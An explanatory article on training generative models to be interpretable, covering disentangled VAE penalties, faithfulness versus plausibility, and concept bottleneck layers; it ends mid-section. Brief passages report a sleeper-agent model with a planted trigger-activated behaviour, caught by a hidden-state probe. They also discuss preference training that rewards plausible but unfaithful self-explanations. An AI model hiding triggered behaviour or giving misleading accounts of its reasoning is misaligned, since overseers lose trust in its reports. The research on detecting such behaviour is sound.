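# Training generative models to be explainable: latent-space regularisation, attention supervision and explanation objectives

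## What it means to build explanations into training

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples to produce new data, such as images, text or protein sequences. Researchers usually try to explain such a model post hoc, which means looking for the words, image regions or internal parts responsible for an output after training is over. The alternative is to change the loss (the number that training reduces), the architecture or the training data so that the finished model has parts a person can inspect. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, separate the two approaches by a causal test. An explanation is intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that editing one of them changes what the model produces. They still count a design as intrinsic when some information bypasses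 those parts, but they regard the bypass as giving up some fidelity for performance.

### Generative models and their parts

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an input into a short vector called the latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of the code, and the decoder receives a random sample from the distribution they define. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, a new sample from the bell curve decodes into something that resembles the training data.

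A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from a random latent code. Its generator turns the code into an image, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the two train against each other. A diffusion model is trained by adding varying amounts of noise to images and having the network estimate that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. In text-to-image systems, a text prompt guides each step.

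An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Training minimises the average of −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Masked diffusion language models apply diffusion to text. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore them. The mask symbol will matter for explanation because the model has been trained on inputs with missing words.

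Most current language models are transformers, which process all positions of a text through a stack of layers. At each layer and position the transformer holds a hidden state, a vector of numbers, and each layer adds its own output to the vector it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models. The last hidden state h gives every candidate token y a score, its logit:

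ℓ_y = h · W_y

Here W_y is a learned vector for that token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Because each logit is a dot product, if a designer can arrange for h to be a sum of named pieces, the logit is exactly the sum of what each piece contributes.

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. From the hidden state at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value vector. With these stacked as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the attention weights are

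A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the length of a query or key vector and the softmax runs along each row. The entry in row i and column j is the share of position j's value that goes into the update at position i, so each row sums to one. Without the division by √d the dot products would grow with the length of the vectors, and nearly all the weight would land on one position. In many text-to-image models the queries come from image regions and the keys from the words of the prompt, and the weights for one word form a map over the picture.

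*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains why a large attention weight from one word to another often fails as an attribution. The weight applies to the hidden state at a word's position, and earlier processing may already have mixed in information from other words or moved the word's own information elsewhere. The paper's example is an older design that placed attention on top of a recurrent network, but the stacked layers of a transformer also mix information across positions.

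### Adding terms to the loss

Most methods for training explainable models fit one formula:

L = L_task + Σ λ_j L_j

L_task is the ordinary loss, such as reconstruction error or next-token error. Each L_j measures one way the model falls short of being explainable, and the weight λ_j sets how much that shortfall counts. If every λ_j is zero, this is standard training. As a weight grows, training puts more emphasis on reducing the corresponding penalty, even if the model fits the data less well. Developers can also change the weights during a run.

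An extra term in the training objective can act on the latent code or hidden state, for example by penalising dimensions that vary together or rewarding a match between one dimension and a human label. A term on the model's weights can push many of them to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. Some methods enforce this as a hard limit after each training step instead of using a penalty. A term on the attention weights can push each position to draw on only a few others, or on those a person has marked. If the model generates a text explanation, a term can score it against a reference.

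These choices yield different amounts of explanation. Barez and colleagues contrast semantic constraints, which tie parts of the model to concepts that people chose beforehand, with structural ones such as sparsity. A model whose weights are mostly zero is easier to analyse, but its loss doesn't give the remaining parts names or meanings, so someone still has to work those out after training. Labels avoid that work but impose what Gao and colleagues call an alignment tax. A representation that must follow human categories may have less capacity for whatever else the task needs, and someone has to supply the labels.

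### Faithfulness and plausibility

A term in the training objective that scores explanations needs a target, and the target determines what kind of explanation the model learns to produce. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Earlier work often conflated the two.

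Combining two of their cases shows the difference. A court uses a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and an added component, trained on reasons written by people, writes a reason for each prediction. Its output will sound like a person's reason because the loss rewarded that, but no part of the training connected it to the computation behind the prediction. A judge who believes the text describes how the system reached its prediction may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

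Chatbots face a version of this problem. Developers commonly train them on human preferences between answers, and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) conjecture in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that this objective may work against faithful accounts of a model's own reasoning. Raters can prefer the better-sounding reason but have no way to check it against the network, so training can reward an explanation for sounding plausible even if it is unfaithful.

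For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they reveal errors, yet every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Researchers instead use indirect tests, typically intervening on the input or hidden states and comparing the result with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

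### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Guide Labs, the company behind the eight-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B, has turned these distinctions into requirements on training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The definition is relative to a stated kind of attribution, set of interventions, error tolerance ξ and coverage threshold ζ.

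1. Nativeness. The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. A probe, meaning a small classifier that a researcher trains afterwards to detect some property in the hidden states, fails this condition: delete the probe and the model generates the same text.
2. Agreement. The explanation predicts how far an intervention will move the logit before anyone carries it out, so that |Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ_y is the observed change and Δ̂ℓ_y the predicted one. Gradients can fail badly here, since they measure the effect of a tiny change. A logit equal to min(x, 1) has slope zero at x = 3, yet setting x to 0 lowers it by 1.
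3. Validity. Training covered the kind of intervention that defines the explanation. Replacing a word with a vector of zeros fails if no training input ever contained one.
4. Interpretation. The description that people read is an accurate account of what the variable encodes. A variable with the label "sports" that also carries information about gender fails, even when its numerical contribution to the output is correct.
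5. Coverage. The named variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder openly. A model fails if nearly all of its prediction runs through that remainder.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what the Guide Labs paper calls causal faithfulness, which means the numbers reported for a variable are correct. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the human description fits and whether the described part matters. A designer needs both because, in the "sports" case, the variable would pass an intervention test perfectly, but its label would still mislead readers about what it represents.

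Each condition corresponds to a change in training. Human-readable labels in the data give interpretation something to aim at. For nativeness and agreement the designers route the output through a concept layer, a layer that expresses the hidden state as named concepts, so that the logit splits into

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. The equation holds exactly whatever the sizes of the terms. If the concepts contribute 0.2 to a logit of 10 and the residual 9.8, the sum is correct and explains almost nothing, which is why the recipe adds losses that shrink the residual. Validity comes from training on masked text, which turns the mask symbol into a trained absence baseline: an input state that the model has learned to treat as missing information. The importance of a word is then the logit with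 the word in place minus the logit with a mask there.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs acknowledge that the guarantee covers only specified questions about an output and leaves most neurons and attention heads unexplained. A concept layer near the output can show that "sports" raised a logit without showing how the layers below computed "sports". Masking one word at a time has a similar limit. If two words carry the same information, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes the answer, so single-word scores do not necessarily predict the effect of a joint removal. Because ξ and ζ are free parameters, calling a model inherently interpretable conveys little unless their values are given. Attention had carried that label before experiments cast doubt on it, and in 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to verify every such label with the same tests they apply to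 post hoc methods.

### The dispute over post hoc explanation

The Guide Labs paper attributes the weaknesses of post hoc methods to standard training, which rewards only prediction. This training doesn't encourage a model to form representations that divide into meaningful units or to behave sensibly on incomplete inputs. Post hoc methods assume that some such structure exists and try to recover it.

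Probes are the clearest case. A probe that reads the grammatical role of a word off a hidden state with high accuracy demonstrates that the information is there. The model may never use it. Some findings are worse than that for the method: Madsen and colleagues reported in 2024 that an untrained model or a randomised dataset can yield correlations with linguistic properties as high as those from a properly trained model. One remedy is to erase the direction that the probe found and see whether the output changes, though a null result settles little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. (Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite hidden states as a few active features, raise their own version of the question whether a feature plays a part in the computation.)

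Methods that remove inputs have a different problem. To measure a word's contribution, a researcher deletes the word or replaces it with a neutral value and records how the output changes. If the training data contained nothing like the altered input, the change reflects both the loss of the word and the model's erratic response to an unfamiliar input, and the measurement cannot separate the two.

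Another objection is based on multiplicity, where two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. An explanation may therefore reflect an accident of the training run. Guide Labs answers that its concept library, absence baseline and additive formula stay fixed from run to run. This gives the runs a common vocabulary but does not by itself make them assign the same contributions, so the objection still partly applies to models with built-in explanations too.

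The case against post hoc methods is strongest for those that only observe or approximate the model. Other post hoc methods intervene directly on internal components and measure how the output changes. Gao and colleagues grant that these methods explain the behaviour under study more faithfully, but object that many small causal effects are hard to assemble into an account of what the model is doing overall.

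Defenders of post hoc methods argue that these methods work on existing models and don't constrain how new ones are trained. Madsen and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies tend to choose capable off-the-shelf models first and think about interpretability later, often because they lack the expertise to build a custom design. Since most research pursues only predictive performance, builders of interpretable models are always catching up. Advocates of intrinsic methods reply that companies should not choose models this way when errors have serious consequences and the law may come to require explanations. They may be right, but auditors still need tools that work on the opaque models they are given.

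A probe may show only that information is present in a model's hidden states, but that is sometimes all an auditor needs to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model whose developers had deliberately given it a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The experimenters built a detector from the average difference between hidden states for a few contrasting prompts, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. Although these prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, on a scale where chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. It may have done so well partly because the two groups of hidden states probably lay far apart in this model, and the experiment does not show how well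 such a detector would find a behaviour that nobody had planted.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds that science often learns from simplifications that are not strictly true, so an approximate explanation can earn trust if it leads to hypotheses that experiments then confirm. Oh restricts the argument to predictive models in science and sets generative models aside. The argument applies poorly when the question is why the model itself produced a certain sentence, because no experiment on nature can check the answer.

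Another advantage of post hoc search over a fixed list of concepts is that it can find something nobody thought to list. Barez and colleagues consider this important for safety, where the most concerning failures may be unforeseen. This is an objection to predefined concepts more than to training for explainability in general, since training a model for sparsity also leaves its features to be discovered.

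The two camps have more in common than their slogans suggest. The 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues describes work that trains general-purpose models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2, on inputs with parts missing, which fixes the removal test without changing the architecture. It also describes training a predictor so that an outside explanation method becomes faithful to it. However, when developers trained an explainer and a predictor jointly, the explainer often learned to encode the answer in its choice of which inputs to highlight, and the predictor could then recover the answer from that choice. The loss was low even though the highlighted words were no longer evidence for the answer.

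## Latent codes whose dimensions carry one meaning each

A latent code is disentangled when each dimension changes only one property of the output, such as an object's size or position. A person can then tell which number determined the object's position and edit that number to move it. VAEs often learn partly disentangled codes without being designed to, and around 2018 several research groups tried to strengthen this tendency by changing the penalty in the loss. Their methods use no labels, which turned out to be a serious weakness because the images alone do not determine which dimensions a model will learn. Other work adds labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

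### The autoencoder objective

A VAE's decoder defines p(x | z), the probability of an image x given a code z. The codes follow a prior p(z), a standard bell curve in every dimension. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability of each training image under the model, but computing it means averaging p(x | z) over every possible code, which is impractical. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, maximised a lower bound instead. Their encoder supplies q(z | x), a distribution over the codes that could plausibly have produced x. Rewriting the average as one over q, and then moving the logarithm inside it (which can only lower the value), gives

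log p(x) = log E_q[p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x)] ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

E_q is the average over codes drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they match. Reversing the signs turns the bound into a loss, with a weight β on the penalty:

L = −E_q[log p(x | z)] + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. The β-VAE usually sets β above 1.

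For a single dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some image, the KL is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). If it instead outputs the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL is zero, but the decoder receives pure noise in this dimension. At β = 1, the informative setting lowers the total loss only if it reduces reconstruction error by more than 0.82 nats. At β = 4, the reduction must be more than 3.3 nats.

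An intermediate setting keeps the mean at 1 and raises the standard deviation to 0.8, which cuts the KL to 0.54 nats but makes the signal noisier. As β grows, the code keeps whatever matters most for rebuilding the image and blurs or drops the rest. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) reports that the values of β that encourage disentangling often make reconstructions less faithful, because the narrower code loses information. A variant, AnnealedVAE, replaces the penalty with γ|KL − C| and raises the target C gradually from zero, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that reduces reconstruction error most.

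When capacity is short, dimensions tend to line up with factors such as size or hue. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) notes that research traces this effect to a computational shortcut. The encoder outputs a separate variance for each dimension and no covariances, so its noise always runs along the axes of the code. If the reconstruction depends heavily on size and only slightly on hue, the code uses less capacity when one dimension encodes size precisely and another encodes hue noisily. A code that mixed the two would need precision in both dimensions to preserve size equally well.

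### Penalising dependence between dimensions

The KL penalty does several jobs at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that its average over the data set splits exactly into a sum:

E_x[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. The mutual information, I(x; z), measures how much information a code carries about the image it came from. The middle term, the total correlation, measures dependence among the dimensions and is zero when they are independent. For two Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, it equals −½ ln(1 − 0.81), or 0.83 nats. The last term measures how far each dimension, taken alone, departs from the prior.

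The β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β, so it discourages dependence between dimensions but also discards information about the image. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE raises only the weight on total correlation and leaves the weights on mutual information and the per-dimension part at 1. Kim and Mnih (2018) independently proposed an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, in *Disentangling by Factorising*.

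The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation. The distribution q(z) mixes the encoder's outputs for every training image, so computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole data set at each training step. β-TCVAE approximates it from the current batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no extra network. FactorVAE trains a discriminator to distinguish codes from shuffled copies. It makes the copies by shuffling each dimension separately across a batch, which preserves the distribution of each dimension but removes the dependence between dimensions. The discriminator outputs D(z), the probability that z is unshuffled, and the average of log(D(z)/(1 − D(z))) over unshuffled codes estimates the total correlation. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, D is 0.5 everywhere and the estimate is zero. Kim and Mnih found that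 the estimate was consistently too low, although the true total correlation still fell during training.

It is still unclear whether penalising mutual information helps or hurts. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in results when they removed the penalty, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls its role controversial. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still separates the amount of information from its arrangement, using β to control how much passes through the code and another term to control how it is distributed across dimensions. It counts a dimension as informative only if its average KL exceeds a threshold.

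### Gains in disentanglement and losses in reconstruction

Measuring disentanglement requires data with known factors, so most experiments used computer-drawn shapes. Kim and Mnih held one factor fixed, let the others vary, encoded the resulting images and looked for the dimension that varied least relative to its usual spread. Their score is how accurately a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from that dimension. They designed it after finding a β-VAE that scored 100% on an earlier measure but did not encode orientation at all. The model had separate dimensions for the other factors, so the earlier measure's classifier could identify orientation by elimination.

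On 737,280 black-and-white images of 2D shapes, FactorVAE reached a best average score of about 0.82, against 0.73 for the β-VAE. Both had a reconstruction error of about 45. On coloured 3D scenes, the best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was about 1.5% lower (3,515 against 3,570). FactorVAE's reconstructions were almost as good as an ordinary VAE's. Neither method reliably captured the 2D images' shape type, which is discrete and fits poorly into a continuous bell curve.

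Chen and colleagues used a different score, the mutual information gap. For each factor, they subtracted the information carried by the second most informative dimension from that carried by the most informative one, then divided by the factor's entropy (its total information). The gap is small if a factor is spread over several dimensions. β-TCVAE had the highest median score, but about half of its runs could still do poorly. On photographs of faces, where no true factors are available and people judge the results by eye, it found 15 attributes. It could produce a completely bald face, which the β-VAE had difficulty doing. In the displayed model, however, moustaches and glasses shared one dimension, and smiles and shadows shared another. Editing such a dimension produces one attribute in one direction and an unrelated one in the other.

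Independence is also the wrong target in some cases. Kim and Mnih point out that total correlation is zero if every dimension collapses to the prior, even though the code then carries no information. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports a less extreme failure, which it calls factor disintegration. A VAE represented the wall colour in a 3D scene with two or more independent dimensions, each controlling a subset of the hues. The code was close to fully independent, but no single dimension represented wall colour.

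GANs have no encoder, so they need a different term. InfoGAN reserves a few latent variables and rewards high mutual information between them and the generated image, using a lower bound because the exact value is intractable. This makes the reserved variables recoverable from the image but does not determine what they will represent. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version on the 2D shapes, with four continuous variables and one three-way variable intended for shape. The continuous variables captured only scale, and the three-way variable tended towards position instead of shape. Kim and Mnih suspected that the method is sensitive to the network's architecture, which they had not tuned extensively.

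Other GAN penalties act on the generator's derivatives. A Hessian penalty pushes the mixed second derivatives ∂²G/∂z_i∂z_j of the generated image G towards zero, so that the effect of changing one dimension does not depend on the values of the others. Jacobian penalties can make the image changes ∂G/∂z_i and ∂G/∂z_j orthogonal, so that different dimensions change the image in different ways. For autoencoders, an attention disentanglement loss similarly separates the image regions tied to different dimensions. These terms constrain how dimensions combine but do not label them.

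### Why images alone cannot fix the axes

All these methods rely on the right factors emerging without anyone specifying them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this cannot work in general. If z has two or more independent dimensions, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every dimension of f(z) depends on every dimension of z.

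Two bell-curve dimensions are enough to see why. Let z₁ set an object's size and z₂ its position, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u₁ and u₂ again follow standard bell curves, and they are independent. A second decoder can convert u back into z and then draw the picture. It produces the same images with the same frequencies as the original, but changing u₁ alone alters both size and position. Since the two models fit any set of images equally well, a method with access only to images has no basis for choosing z over u. Total correlation is zero in both cases, so penalising it does not help either. For other distributions with independent dimensions, the proof reshapes each dimension into a bell curve, mixes the dimensions, and then reverses the reshaping.

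The theorem does not rule out success on a particular data set. A VAE's axis-aligned noise, for instance, favours some codes over others that would generate the same images. The favoured code may or may not match the factors a person cares about, depending on the data, and checking this requires labels.

Locatello and colleagues then measured how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets with known factors. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Because of the seed, models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good ones.

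They also tried to identify good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL penalty and estimated total correlation were not consistently related to the scores. Settings that worked well on one labelled data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59.3% of the time on a different data set, and 54.9% of the time when the score changed too, compared with 80.7% when both stayed the same. Someone who trains such a model without labels therefore still needs them to find out whether the run succeeded, which removes much of the advantage.

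The penalties mostly act on random samples from the encoder, but people who inspect a code normally read the encoder's means. In the same study, stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the samples but increased that of the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means. Designers should evidently apply the constraint to the variable they want people to read.

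The study fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with strengths outside that range, and nearly all its images were simple. It found no reliable sign that disentangled codes let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. It did not test whether people understand such codes better, and Locatello and colleagues named interpretability as a promising place to look for benefits. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a code can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

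### Weak labels and sparse causes

One way around the theorem is to use weaker information than full labels. Locatello and colleagues suggested using knowledge of which images belong together, letting a model interact with its surroundings, or using the order of frames in a video. A single pair of images can resolve the ambiguity between z and u. If two pictures differ only in position, by one unit of z₂, the z code changes in one dimension while the u code changes by 0.71 in both. A loss that favours changes in few dimensions then selects z, without anyone having to measure position. However, the pairs must vary each factor separately. If size and position always changed together, the pairs could not be used to work out how to separate them.

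The other way is to make assumptions about how the data were generated. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) assume causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that can explain the observations. They model text-to-image generation as a hierarchy of concepts with the text prompt at the top, in which each higher-level concept depends on a limited set of lower-level parts. For example, "bicycle" requires wheels, a frame and handlebars in a coherent arrangement.

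Their proof needs each part to have a distinctive pattern of connections: among the higher-level concepts that depend on it, some group must have that part and no other in common. Suppose "car" depends on wheels and doors, and "bicycle" on wheels and a frame. Wheels are then the only part the two share. The theorem compares the true model with any rival that generates the same images and in which no concept depends on more parts than it truly does. Under the theorem's conditions, each variable in the rival model satisfies

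ẑ_i = h_i(z_π(i))

where π only reorders the variables and h_i is an invertible function. Every learned variable therefore corresponds to exactly one true variable, possibly on a different scale. The mixing trick fails here because it adds connections. If someone replaced wheels and doors with two mixtures of them, "bicycle" would depend on both mixtures and the frame, which makes three parts where the true model has two.

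This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it assumes much more. Besides sparse connections, it requires that the image fully reveal the concepts, that the distributions be smooth, and that changes in higher-level concepts affect the lower-level ones in sufficiently varied ways. The prompts provide this variation at the top, and the proof works down the hierarchy one level at a time. Data can violate these conditions. Kong and colleagues note that if knights and horses always appear together, a model will learn them as one concept.

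They tested the idea post hoc, on two image generators that had already been trained without the sparsity constraint, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the models' hidden states at three noise levels and used a causal discovery algorithm to connect the resulting features. The graphs were too dense to read without enforced sparsity, but too much sparsity meant they no longer accounted for the image. The strongest feature covered 53% of the picture on average at the noisiest level, where a diffusion model determines the overall layout, and 27% at the least noisy level.

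Kong and colleagues also suppressed features related to nudity in Stable Diffusion. On prompts written to provoke nude images, a nudity detector's score fell from 98.7 to 0.66, while a standard measure of image quality on ordinary prompts barely worsened, from 16.71 to 17.02 (lower is better). They claim the best results on all four sets of test prompts, although other methods score better on two of them in their own table. The edits are good evidence that the features influence the image, but much weaker evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows the true variables behind a photograph and a feature that is useful for controlling an image need not correspond to one of them.

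### Ordering a dimension by a known attribute

Designers who already know which attribute they want can tie it to a dimension directly. Pati and Lerch (2019), in *Latent Space Regularization for Explicit Control of Musical Attributes*, added a loss to a VAE for short melodies so that one latent dimension would rise with an attribute such as rhythmic complexity:

L_attr = mean over i, j of (tanh(z_i − z_j) − sgn(a_i − a_j))²

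Here z_i is the value of the chosen dimension for melody i, and a_i is the melody's attribute. The function sgn gives the sign of its input as 1, 0 or −1, and tanh maps any difference smoothly to a value between −1 and 1 so that training can use its gradient.

If the encoder places two melodies with complexities 5 and 3 at 0.2 and 0.7, their order is wrong. For the pair (1, 2), tanh(−0.5) is −0.46 and the target is 1, so the squared error is 2.14. The pair (2, 1) gives the same error, and each melody compared with itself gives zero, so the loss, which is the mean over the four entries, is 1.07. Swapping the two positions reduces the loss to 0.14. Moving them two units apart in the right order brings it below 0.001.

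The loss depends only on order. Complexities of 5 and 4.9 would produce exactly the same values, so a person can read the dimension as "more" or "less" but not in the attribute's own units. The loss also needs an attribute value for every training example. Pati and Lerch could calculate these values from the notes with a formula, so they didn't need manual labels.

The training data were single bars of folk melodies. With the loss, a regression on the chosen dimension alone scored 0.84 for rhythmic complexity and 0.96 for pitch range in separate models, and averaged 0.90 in a model that ordered both attributes. Without the loss, the average was close to zero. All the models reconstructed about 99% of held-out music correctly, so the ordering did not noticeably reduce reconstruction accuracy. Raising the complexity dimension also made the generated bars more complex, which shows that the decoder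 used it.

The loss does not stop other dimensions from encoding rhythm too, nor does it stop the rhythm dimension from encoding something else as long as its values stay in the right order. This problem, called concept leakage, becomes likely when attributes are correlated in the data, and it also occurs in concept layers.

In *Interpretable Representation Learning of Cardiac MRI via Attribute Regularization*, Di Folco, Bercea and colleagues ordered each of six latent dimensions by one of six related attributes of heart scans: the volumes of the left ventricle, the right ventricle and the heart muscle, each measured when the heart is full and when it has contracted. Their loss averages absolute errors instead of squared ones and multiplies the latent differences by an adjustable scale. They used a 128-dimensional code and scans of 5,360 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study.

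VAEs tend to produce blurry scans, so Di Folco and colleagues combined the attribute loss with a soft introspective VAE (SIVAE), whose encoder and decoder train against each other. The encoder learns to give real images codes close to the prior and generated images codes far from it, while the decoder learns to generate images whose codes are also close to the prior. The researchers compared the combined model, AR-SIVAE, with a β-VAE, a β-VAE with the attribute loss (Attri-VAE) and a SIVAE without the attribute loss.

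| Model | Attribute loss | Perceptual error, full / contracted heart (lower is better) | Prediction of a volume from its best dimension | Lead over the next-best dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | no | 0.36 / 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Attri-VAE | yes | 0.37 / 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| SIVAE | no | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| AR-SIVAE | yes | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The attribute loss made the volumes far easier to predict from single dimensions and raised the perceptual error by at most 0.02. Adversarial training removed most of the blur. The blurry models scored slightly better on an older similarity measure (0.51 for Attri-VAE on full hearts against 0.47 for AR-SIVAE), but Di Folco and colleagues note that this measure often doesn't reflect differences people notice.

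The last column shows that, with the attribute loss, the dimension that best predicted a volume was barely better than the next-best one. Di Folco and colleagues attribute this to correlation between the volumes, since a dimension ordered by one volume also predicts the others. A cardiologist could therefore read a volume's approximate rank from its dimension, but could not assume that changing this dimension alters only that volume. The scans came from people who reported no cardiovascular disease, so the ordering might also fail on diseased hearts. AR-SIVAE is also hard to train because it has many settings to tune.

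### Anchoring a single concept

A lighter intervention fixes the location of one concept and leaves the model free to arrange the rest. An exploratory experiment tested this on an autoencoder with a few hundred parameters that compressed red, green and blue values into a four-dimensional code. For colours labelled "red", an extra loss penalised the distance between the code and the point (1, 0, 0, 0). The labels were deliberately patchy, to imitate those that people could realistically provide for large amounts of text. Pure red received the label about half the time, and a darker red at 80% brightness only about 5% of the time.

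Red settled near its assigned point, and the other vivid colours spread around it in a circle like a colour wheel, although none of them had an anchor. Other loss terms helped produce this arrangement by encouraging codes of length one, keeping different colours apart and pushing hues into the first two dimensions. Colours also have a simple geometry, so the result is weak evidence of how concepts in language would arrange themselves around an anchor.

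The method is appealing because a designer knows before training begins where to look for a concept. One could, as proposed, label a small sample of malicious text, for example, and anchor its hidden states in a language model from the start of training, so that an auditor could later monitor or suppress that direction. The colour experiment did not test such control. Suppression would work only if the model stored most of its information about malice at the anchor, but a loss that attracts labelled examples to one place does not prevent the model from storing the same information elsewhere.

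## Concept layers in image, protein and text generators

A concept layer constrains a model more than an anchor does, because the model has to compute a value for each named concept before producing its output. The design first appeared in 2020 in image classifiers, as the concept bottleneck model, and Steerling-8B uses a version of it.

### From classifiers to generators

In a concept bottleneck classifier for birds, one part of the network predicts attributes such as wing colour from a photograph, and a second part predicts the species from the attribute scores. Training adds a concept loss, which measures errors in the predicted attributes, to the usual species loss. If the model gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that score and get a new species prediction.

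The correction can't set a concept's probability to exactly 0 or 1, because a sigmoid function converts each score z into a probability, and no finite score gives either value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual workaround is to set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in the data.

No practical list of concepts describes everything in a picture of a bird, even if a few attributes may be enough to identify the bird. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its image generators an extra channel, the residual of the concept layer, for whatever the named concepts omit. The paper measures image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and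 real images (lower is better). Removing the channel from a GAN raised its FID to 44.1, while the complete models whose quality the paper reports score between 8 and 10 on faces.

If the extra channel, the residual, also carries information about smiling, the generator need not use the "smiling" variable, and editing that variable will then have little effect. The concept layer was meant to solve this problem, so much of the work on these models is about keeping named concepts out of the residual.

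### Editing concepts in an image generator

The design has three parts. The first part of the network turns its input into a vector h. The concept layer computes two vectors from h for each concept i, one for the concept being present (w_i⁺) and one for its absence (w_i⁻), and a small classifier estimates the probability ĉ_i that it is present. The layer then mixes the two:

w_i = ĉ_i w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) w_i⁻

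The last part of the network produces the image from the k mixed vectors and one more vector, w_{k+1}, for the unknown concepts. To add a smile, a user sets ĉ_i to 1, so that w_i becomes w_i⁺, and reruns the last part. The concept layer is the first layer of the decoder in a VAE, in the middle of the denoising network in a diffusion model, and at the generator's input in a GAN.

The training loss is

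L = L_task + α L_con + β L_orth

L_task is again the ordinary loss, and L_con is the cross-entropy between the estimated probabilities and the concept labels. The orthogonality loss, L_orth, is the average of |cos(w_i, w_{k+1})| over the named concepts. It pushes the unknown vector towards a right angle with each concept vector.

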